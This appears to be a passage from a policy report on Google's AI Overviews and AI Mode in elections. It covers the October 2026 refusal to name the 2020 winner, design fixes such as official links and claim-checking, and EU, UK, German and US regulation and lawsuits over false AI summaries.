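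By September, Google was describing a different approach. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) said the company was adding polling locations, registration deadlines and other official data to AI Overviews and AI Mode, along with live results from the Associated Press. Google's standing elections page, *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, also promises direct links to official resources. Neither page mentions withholding overviews. Nix reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were all relaxing their restrictions on questions about the midterms.

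### Why AI Mode would not name the 2020 winner

On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot in which Google's AI Mode declined to say who won the 2020 presidential election. When other people tried the question the next day, AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred them to the Federal Election Commission for 2020, Bickerton reports. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, put the same question to Gemini, which named Biden and gave the correct vote totals.

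The answer depended on where the search seemed to come from. Ars Technica got direct answers when it routed its connection through Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, according to Molloy. A Fast Company reporter in Britain also got Biden's name, until she made her connection appear American.

Google blamed a "technical gap" that it said affected answers about 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. It said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. Molloy guesses that this check failed and the system sent people elsewhere because it could not confirm an answer.

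Some details fit this explanation. AI Mode also gave no answer when asked whether Trump had won in 2020, which seems unlikely if the aim was to favour him. Minutes before posting the first 2020 screenshot, the same Bluesky user had posted another refusal, to a question about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. The foreign answers make sense if Google ran the check only on US searches, but they would also fit a deliberate restriction on American users. Google did not explain the difference, and as Molloy says, nobody outside the company can find out the reason.

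The incident shows a risk of withholding answers in any product, although it involved AI Mode and doesn't show that AI Overviews refused the same question. If a search engine names the winner of every election except one, people may conclude that that election's result is in doubt. Google could have discovered the problem by asking the same question about each recent election before voters did.

### Links and text from election offices

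States United wants every answer about elections to include a direct link to the state's election website, even when the answer is only a list of links. It also recommends a fixed banner, outside the AI's text, that links to a nonpartisan voting service. That link would remain even if the summary were wrong or Google changed its format again. Anthropic already uses a banner in Claude to send people to TurboVote, a service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works.

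Google has used fixed panels for years. In 2022, it put the dates of state primaries at the top of results with help from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, according to Google's *How we're supporting the 2022 U.S. midterm elections*. After that election, Google's *Recapping our work on the 2022 U.S. midterm elections* (2022) called its election features one of the most effective ways to connect people with reliable information, citing record searches for "where to vote near me". Those searches show that people wanted the information, but not that the panels helped them find it.

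The best test would be to show the panel to a random half of voters, then ask all of them when and where to vote. The burden on a provider is small, since a banner takes up little space and does not need to be generated for each search. The main weakness is that a link does not correct a wrong date beside it. In the field experiment on clicking, most people who saw an overview did not follow any link to an outside website.

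Search providers could go further and show official information directly. Google already gets some of its voting data from Democracy Works, which collects polling places, early voting sites, ballot drop-off locations and deadlines from election officials. The data cover elections in communities of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), so voters in smaller places may still depend on other sources Google finds. A database of dates and locations also may not include the exceptions that chatbots got wrong in ISD's test, such as when officials can count a ballot in an undated envelope.

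For those rules, Google could quote the official page word for word, as a featured snippet does. States United comes close to proposing this when it asks companies to put state and local government sources ahead of Wikipedia and news sites. It also wants them to connect their systems to official candidate filings, which could fix many of the incomplete candidate lists.

Quoting would stop the AI from changing the meaning of a rule, but it would not help if the page were out of date. Legal wording can also be hard to understand, and a short extract may leave out an exception further down the page. BallotBot, the chatbot with encouraging results, explained an official guide in its own words, so those results support using official sources more than quoting them. No one seems to have tested whether voters understand quoted rules better than an AI summary of the same page.

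Google's competitors vary in how much they do:

- OpenAI brought Democracy Works data on registration, deadlines and polling places directly into ChatGPT in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).
- Microsoft had promised before the 2024 election to work with partners to show reliable election sources on Bing, but Bernard found no updated plan for the midterms by June 2026.
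- Perplexity, an AI search company, opened an election hub in November 2024 with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works. It was no longer active in June 2026.
- xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policy.

### Moving overviews or letting people turn them off

Moving overviews down the page, or to the separate tab that Maarten Sap suggests, would make ordinary links easier to see, but people who want a quick answer would have to scroll or click more. In the mock-page experiment, placing a slanted summary lower on the page only partly reduced its influence. Google instead expanded overviews in August 2026 to show more information and detail, according to WinFuture's *Google gegen Website-Betreiber* (2026).

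An off switch would address the complaint that people never chose to consult an AI. Common Sense Media criticises Google for not offering one, mainly out of concern for children, who use Search on school devices, in libraries and on their own phones. A switch that schools or parents could control might therefore matter more than one hidden in each person's settings.

Agarwal and Sen's field experiment suggests that turning overviews off would barely reduce adults' satisfaction, since people who lost them without knowing it were just as happy with Google. But an optional off switch would probably attract people who already distrust AI. Those who believe whatever appears at the top of the page would have little reason to look for it.

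Search providers could make overviews opt-in, so that people see only links unless they ask for a summary. Google did this in its 2023 trial. The disadvantage is that someone who struggles to read a county website might never discover that a plainer answer was available.

Providers could compromise by keeping the overview closed until the searcher clicks a button to open it. Searchers would choose each time, without having to find a setting. The ADM+S Centre recommends sections that people can expand or collapse, but to make long summaries easier to read. A provider could test whether closing the whole overview by default leads more voters to the official site. Websites may also want to keep their pages out of overviews, a separate choice that regulators have taken up.

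### Labels and displayed uncertainty

Search providers could at least clearly label overviews as machine-written. Such a label made readers slightly more cautious in the experiment by Li and Aral. Google's longer explanation of how overviews work seems less useful, since it mainly reassured people new to AI.

Labels could also explain why an overview is missing. "We don't summarise election results" would be more informative to a voter than "not available", and easier for outsiders to check. The ADM+S Centre also proposes showing how many sources support each citation and ranking the sources by authority. These changes might help people choose a link, but the number of sources could make an answer look better checked than it is, given that even invalid links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

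Search providers could also show how confident the AI is in each part of its answer. Li and Aral tested this by colouring the text. One version marked only low-confidence passages, in orange. The other also marked high-confidence passages, in green. Designers generally expect the green passages to increase trust.

Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share compared with an AI answer that had no colours. The drop was larger with orange alone, but adding green did not fully restore trust. Li and Aral conclude that showing uncertainty reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite prove this, because nobody saw an answer with only green passages. The orange passages may have caused the whole drop, and the green ones may have made it smaller.

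Lower trust would be useful if it applied mainly to false statements. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results don't show whether they distrusted the orange passages more than the green ones. If an overview gives a correct registration deadline and an uncertain office address, colouring that makes a voter doubt both would warn them about the address but also make them less likely to trust a deadline they need.

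The colours did not encourage checking either, as participants who saw them clicked less and spent less time on the answers than people who saw the same text without highlighting. In the trivia experiment by Sap's group, participants did check more when doubt was expressed in words, though they had not yet seen an answer. A plain sentence such as "This deadline may have changed, so check with your county" might work better than colours, but it would need to be tested separately.

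The effect also varied by subject. Highlighting clearly reduced trust in results about inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not in results about gun control, police oversight, immigration or jobs lost to AI. Li and Aral did not ask about voting rules, on which people may have fewer fixed opinions and more reason to check what they read.

### Checking claims before people see them

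If a system can tell that a statement lacks support, it could remove the statement instead of marking it with a colour for the reader to interpret. Before showing an overview, Google could split it into separate claims, compare each one with the cited pages, and delete or rewrite any that the pages don't support. Xu and colleagues used the first two steps to audit finished overviews.

Their results suggest that such a check is practical, since human reviewers agreed with all 60 of the program's rejections in their sample. With only 60 cases, though, up to about 5% of such rejections could still be wrong.

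The bigger weakness is the 17% or so of facts that the program missed when it split the overviews into claims. If those facts are unsupported as often as the others, and the program judges the rest perfectly, the check would work like this:

unsupported facts that remain = 11% × 17% ≈ 2% of all facts

That would be a large improvement on the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. But the result depends on what Google does with a failed claim. If it withheld every overview that contained a failed claim, it would remove about 58% of overviews. Deleting single sentences would preserve more of the answers, but might remove a condition or warning that the reader needs.

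The check would also take computing power and time, since a typical overview cites eight pages. Google could begin with voting and health, where mistakes matter most. Xu and colleagues did not propose this use of their method.

An overview that copied last year's deadline from an old county page would pass even a perfect citation check. For voting questions, the claims would also have to match current official data. Google says it already checks election answers against outside records, and the October refusals show what can happen when those records have a gap. If a check fails, it would be safer to send voters to the official page and explain that the system could not confirm the answer.

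### Corrections and published tests

Google relies partly on people pointing out its mistakes. It told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that it uses examples of misread pages and missing context to improve its systems (*Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*). Corrections can be quick, as when Molloy found that AI Mode was naming Biden again about 19 hours after the first screenshot of the 2020 refusal.

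But that error was easy to spot, and journalists were asking about it. A wrong ballot deadline in one county might affect only a few hundred people, none of whom would know to report it. Election officials are more likely to notice, so a provider could give them a direct way to report errors and promise to remove or correct a disputed answer within hours. The provider would need to verify who was complaining, because campaigns might try to use the channel to remove accurate but unwelcome information.

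Corrections also come too late for people who have already read the answer. Google could put a correction notice on later searches about the same election, but someone who thinks they know the deadline may not search again.

Showing how other users rated an answer would be a poor substitute. Li and Aral displayed randomly generated figures for the share of users who had found an answer helpful. People trusted the answer more when the figure was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%. If a wrong answer misled many users into rating it helpful, their ratings could therefore lead others to trust it too.

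Published tests would help catch errors that nobody reports. A provider could ask its system the same voting questions in every state each week before an election, and again whenever it changed the model. It could then publish the answers, the error rates and the share of searches for which it withheld an overview. Gardner's study shows that outsiders can collect answers on a large scale, but they can't see which rule or failed check produced a refusal.

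Li and Aral also want companies to publish their design experiments. They argue that only search engines can test design changes on real users and that the companies are unlikely to release the results. The first claim is too pessimistic, since Agarwal and Sen hid overviews with a browser extension. Researchers could use a similar extension to close overviews by default, add an official link or change a label. They would still need Google's cooperation to test new ways of writing or checking the answers, and to reach people on phones, because Agarwal and Sen's extension worked only on desktop.

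## What regulators and courts require

Search companies can reverse any design change unless a law stops them. As of the end of 2026, no law in the European Union, Britain or the United States seems to require an AI overview to be correct. Existing rules require Google to assess risks, let websites keep their pages out of overviews, or allow people to sue over damage to their reputation. Much of the legal activity concerns publishers' lost visits and Google's market power, and a win for publishers would not necessarily help a voter who sees the wrong deadline.

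| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to assess and reduce risks | Binding | Risks to elections and public debate, including false information |
| EU election guidelines of 2024 | Advice on how to meet that duty | False information |
| German complaint to the EU's platform regulators | Filed September 2025 | Lost traffic, media diversity, false information |
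| EU competition investigation | Opened December 2025, with no deadline | Market power |
| German media regulators' decision | Enforceable since July 2026; the one-month period for appeals has ended | Visibility of journalism |
| UK publisher opt-out | Binding since 3 December 2026, apart from page-level controls | Market power, lost traffic |
| UK fair ranking rule | Imposed June 2026 | Market power |
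| UK user choice rule | Proposal | Market power |
| Munich injunction | Interim ruling of May 2026, which Google said it would appeal | False information about companies |
| US and Canadian defamation suits | No final ruling reported | False information about people and companies |

### The EU's duty to assess risks

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing. Under Article 34, the companies that run these services must assess the risks they create, including foreseeable harm to elections and public debate. They must do this every year and before launching a feature that could seriously affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps against the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance, and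 the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The duty covers how Google designs and runs its system, so one bad answer probably doesn't break the law. An overview that gave voters in a Bavarian town the wrong closing time for polling stations would be a bigger legal problem for Google if the company knew that overviews often got voting times wrong and had done nothing about it.

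In the spring of 2024, the Commission published guidelines on protecting elections, with a section on generative AI. It advised companies to base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and to make sure any references are accurate. It also advised them to warn users about possible errors, test their systems before an election by trying to provoke bad answers, and measure how accurate the answers are. Companies can choose other methods, but the Commission may ask them to show that these work equally well. The guidelines came out shortly before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, so they cover generative AI in general.

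These guidelines come closer than any other official document to addressing wrong answers about voting. But the public can't easily tell whether Google follows them, because a company can report that it tests election answers without publishing the questions or the error rate.

In September 2025, an alliance of German media groups, associations and campaigners complained to the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Act in Germany. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) reports that the alliance accused Google of violating key provisions of the Act. According to MLex's *Google sees complaint over AI Overviews filed by German media* (2025), the complainants object that overviews divert visits and advertising money from independent publishers, threaten media diversity and may spread misinformation through an opaque model. According to heise online's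 *AI summaries*, they want the Commission to open proceedings because it supervises the largest services.

The complaint combines harms that need different evidence. A fall in clicks can support the argument about publishers' income, but showing a risk to elections would require data on how often overviews mislead voters. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has said that the Commission is examining how overviews work and how they fit with copyright law. Such an examination comes before any formal proceedings. heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* adds that the Act, the EU's competition rules and its media freedom law could also apply.

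Article 40 of the Act could also help researchers get the missing data. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large search engines if they need it to study risks in the EU, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A research team could ask Google how often it withheld overviews before an election, which checks blocked them, and how many people saw an answer before Google corrected it. Outside audits can't recover most of this. Google can ask the authorities to change a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, so access may be slow and incomplete.

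### Competition and media law

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a separate investigation into whether Google had abused its market power. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* describes the concern that Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse. The investigation also covers the use of YouTube videos to train AI models. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune (2025).

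The Commission is using its long-standing competition rules for this case rather than the newer Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest technology companies. It therefore has to show that Google's conduct broke the law, and it has no legal deadline for finishing.

The European Publishers Council (2026) filed its own competition complaint in February. It argues that Google has turned a service that sent readers to other sites into an "answer engine" that replaces the publishers' work. This argument doesn't depend on whether overviews are accurate, and an accurate summary of a newspaper article may be a better substitute for it than an inaccurate one. A fine or compulsory payments could still help voters indirectly if the money sustained local election reporting.

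On 14 July 2026, the Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), which represents Germany's 14 state media authorities, announced that German media law covers AI Overviews and Perplexity, according to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*. ZAK found that Google had broken rules on transparency and discrimination. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, ZAK reasoned that an overview is Google's own content, so placing it above links to journalism favours Google over other publishers. The decisions took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to appeal.

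ZAK treats Google as an intermediary as well as the summary's author, because Google's choice of links affects which news outlets people find. Law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch, whose legal opinion supports the regulators, recommend a separate legal category for AI search engines.

The Decoder doubts that moving the links higher would bring back many readers, since people rarely click once they think they have an answer. That may be too pessimistic, because in the American field experiment on clicking, only overviews at the top of the page reduced clicks, although Google had chosen where to put them. Neither moving the links nor disclosing how Google selects them would correct a wrong date in the summary.

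### Britain's opt-out for websites

Google uses the same crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their contents, for its ordinary results and for overviews. A site that blocked the crawler would disappear from both. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company. It imposed the first rule on 3 June 2026.

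The CMA's binding *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI features, both for training models and for grounding, which here means using the pages to write and check answers. Google can't lower a site's position in ordinary results for opting out, or get around an opt-out by obtaining the same content elsewhere. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people use their content in AI features.

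Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. By then, Google had to let publishers withhold a whole section of a website, such as everything under "/elections/". It has until 3 March 2027 to offer the same choice for single pages, which it told the regulator would take more engineering work. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, but websites in any country can use them.

InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that Google began testing an opt-out switch with some British website owners on the day the CMA announced its decision. A site that uses it gets no visits from AI Overviews or AI Mode, but its place in the ordinary results should stay the same. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. Outside Britain the offer would be voluntary, so Google could withdraw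 it.

A publisher that opts out alone may gain very little. If five newspapers report the same change to polling hours and one opts out, Google can still write an overview from the other four. The overview will still appear above the fifth newspaper's link, but will no longer include a link to that newspaper. Opting out has more effect if many publishers do it together, or if the publisher opting out has information that nobody else can supply.

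The CMA hopes that the choice to opt out will help publishers negotiate with Google. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, sets out a plan to monitor whether Google makes more deals to pay for content. However, some deals may limit the new right. Tobitt's *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (2026) reports that new agreements with Google mean publishers can't opt out. Google might defend such a term as part of what it pays for, but the notice forbids it to "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls. The CMA may have to decide whether a paid promise not to opt out breaks that rule.

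The opt-out could make answers about voting better or worse. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who puts content on the web, so a local council could withhold its election pages if it feared that Google would misstate them. Google might then show no overview, or it might write one from an old news story or a forum post. If the most reliable sites opted out, overviews would lose the sources that States United wants Google to use more.

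The only part of the requirement that deals directly with truth makes Google publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures the "factuality" of its AI features. Google doesn't have to reach any level of accuracy or publish the results of its measurements. The CMA's later summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), adds that Google must explain how it monitors whether its credits are accurate and how publishers can report mistakes.

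Some publishers wanted a special complaints procedure for incorrect attribution, but the CMA saw no convincing case for one. It thought that Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons might resolve some concerns, and that publishers could withdraw the affected pages if the buttons didn't. But Google argued that withdrawing individual pages would not solve systemic problems, because its AI does not give the same response every time.

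Several publishers also wanted an independent audit of compliance at the start, which Google called inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA instead requires Google to report every six months for the first year and then annually, as long as the CMA is satisfied. It can order an outside review later. Many publishers would also have preferred Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA considered this about as effective as the controls but less proportionate, and said someone would still have to monitor how Google used the crawled pages.

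Britain has a second rule in place and a third under discussion. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to warn publishers about important changes. *Google's general search services* (CMA, 2026) sets out a proposed requirement on user choice. The CMA published the responses in October and was still analysing them. Fair ranking might stop Google from favouring its business partners in an overview, but a fairly chosen page can still contain outdated information, such as last year's deadline.

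### The Munich ruling on false statements

Someone harmed by a false overview can try suing Google. The main question is whether the overview is Google's own statement or only a way of showing other people's statements. A regional court in Munich decided on 28 May 2026 that it was Google's own (LG München I, 2026).

Two related Munich publishing companies brought the case. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also stated that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, changed names often and ignored complaints. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned a different company and didn't mention the publishers.

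The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyers to an online form. The publishers say that a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company.

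Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that the links made this clear. The judges disagreed for two reasons. The overview had its own wording and structure, with a summary, a list of supposed warning signs and advice on what to do. More importantly, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. An audit would class the overview as both inaccurate and ungrounded.

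Under a 2018 decision by Germany's highest civil court, search engines normally have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that they can't check every page they find. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used.

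The judges also rejected Google's argument that users can check the sources. They accepted that users can, but held that a publisher is responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be lawful for people who read only the headline. They added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This fits the evidence that most people who see an overview don't open any outside website.

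Google also claimed that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges said it had given no evidence for this. They decided that the Digital Services Act's protection for companies hosting other people's content did not apply. That protection is separate from the duty to assess risks, so losing it does not release Google from that duty.

The judgment is an interim injunction, narrower than some headlines implied, and the court refused part of what the publishers had asked for. The judges left open whether Google has to check a statement before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. If a higher court limits the duty to cases where Google has received a complaint, Google could keep publishing overviews without checking each one in advance. But once it received a complaint, it could no longer wait to act until the violation was obvious. Each breach of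 the injunction can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

The German ruling against Google isn't final, and Google will appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google, in its response, repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify". Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks the falsehood in the case is ordinary but the theory of liability is unusual.

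Other German courts may reach similar results on different legal grounds. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compared the Munich judgment with a second decision and concluded that providers lose most of their special protection once a court treats AI output as their own statement. Heise online reports that the Regional Court in Frankfurt has said false AI information about a company could count as unfair obstruction of a competitor.

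Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) suggests that the Munich ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews if it stands, because Google produces so many wrong summaries. But very few of those errors could lead to a similar case. A false accusation against a candidate might, because it damages a particular person. A wrong registration deadline harms nobody's reputation, so voters it misled would need a different legal claim and would have to prove that the overview kept them from voting.

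### American lawsuits and Section 230

In the United States, the first obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect content that the service helped to create. A list of links is clearly protected. An overview is harder to classify, because Google's model writes the sentences but takes much of the information from other people's pages.

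Baughman, a free-speech lawyer, argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 does not protect AI output. The answer may depend on whether the output is grounded in a source. If an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper, Google can argue that the newspaper provided the information. If no source contains the accusation, as in the Munich case, it is hard to say who other than Google could have provided it.

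One of the best tests so far is a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, former customers had searched Google and then believed that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The state had never sued it. The company sued in March 2025, and the case was still pending when Baughman wrote.

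In this case, unlike most complaints about overviews, people say they read the answer and acted on it. Wolf River still has to show that the overview caused the cancellations, and Google can argue about what its sources said.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Claims Journal (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI portrayed him as a child rapist and a financial criminal. His complaint is mainly about Google's chatbot and other AI models, so a ruling might not settle how the law treats search overviews. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued in Ontario after an AI summary from Google falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier on Security described that case as ongoing in June 2026.

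Even without Section 230's protection, Google would not be liable for every falsehood, because the First Amendment also limits defamation claims. A politician or other public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This standard is hard to apply to a sentence that no employee read before it appeared. A candidate's best evidence might be a complaint that Google received and ignored.

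American judges may also be more receptive to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge did so partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist who got the answer had not believed it. Google could point to its own warnings, but the journalist had chosen to use a chatbot and knew its limits, which is not true of everyone who sees an overview.

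In the United States, Penske Media, which owns The Hollywood Reporter and Variety, sued Google in September 2025 over lost visits and income. It was the first news publisher to sue Google over AI Overviews, according to Brooker. Like the European competition cases, the suit is about publishers' financial losses, and it would apply even if the overviews contained no errors.

### State election laws

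American states run elections, and more than half have passed laws on AI in elections. These laws mostly deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. Deepfake rules don't cover a written AI answer that gives voters the wrong registration deadline.

Several states also ban people from knowingly spreading false information about when, where or how to vote. These laws fit the harm better, but they require knowledge or intent. They could apply to someone who plants a false date on a website so that Google will repeat it, but would rarely apply to Google for an accidental error, at least until an election office had reported the error. No state seems to require search companies to answer voting questions accurately or to link to the official election website.

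A state that tried to add such a duty could come into conflict with federal law. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. That law covered users' posts. A rule about text that Google's AI writes would be more likely to survive if courts decide that Section 230 doesn't cover overviews, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

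### Objections to regulating answers

A regulator that could punish inaccurate political answers would have to decide which answers are accurate. That is easy for the date of an election but much harder for "did the government cut hospital waiting times", where the result depends on the starting year and the measure. Officials who owe their jobs to the government might be tempted to treat a critical summary as a false one. The EU's system carries some of this risk because the Commission both proposes EU laws and supervises the largest platforms. The Commission oversees a company's system as a whole, so it has less control over any particular answer, but a company that fears a fine may still avoid summaries that annoy officials.

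ZAK's approach raises a milder version of the problem. Under a rule that protects the visibility of journalism, nobody has to judge whether an overview is true, but someone has to decide which sites count as journalism. A county election office or a volunteer fact-checker might be more useful to a voter than a newspaper and still fall outside the definition.

Liability also creates a risk that Google will remove too much. An overview of a small company or a local candidate earns Google almost nothing, while a lawsuit over it could be expensive, so the cheapest response to any complaint is to delete the overview, even if it was correct. A candidate with a real conviction for fraud could complain to keep it out of the summary. A company would have a similar incentive to hide genuine bad reviews, such as those from the publishers' customers that Google cited in its defence in Munich.

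Over-removal does less damage here than on a social network, where deleting a post can make its content unavailable. If Google withholds an overview, the newspaper's report of the conviction still appears in the links below, so the removal mainly affects people who would not have opened them. A court could reduce the loss further by ordering Google to remove only the false sentence, as the Munich judges did by listing the specific claims Google must not repeat.

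Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating procedure. They could require published tests and a fast correction channel for election offices, and make search companies record what each overview said and how many people saw it. This would give a government no say over how Google summarises a politician's record. Choosing the test questions would still be difficult, because a company that knows them in advance can correct only those answers.
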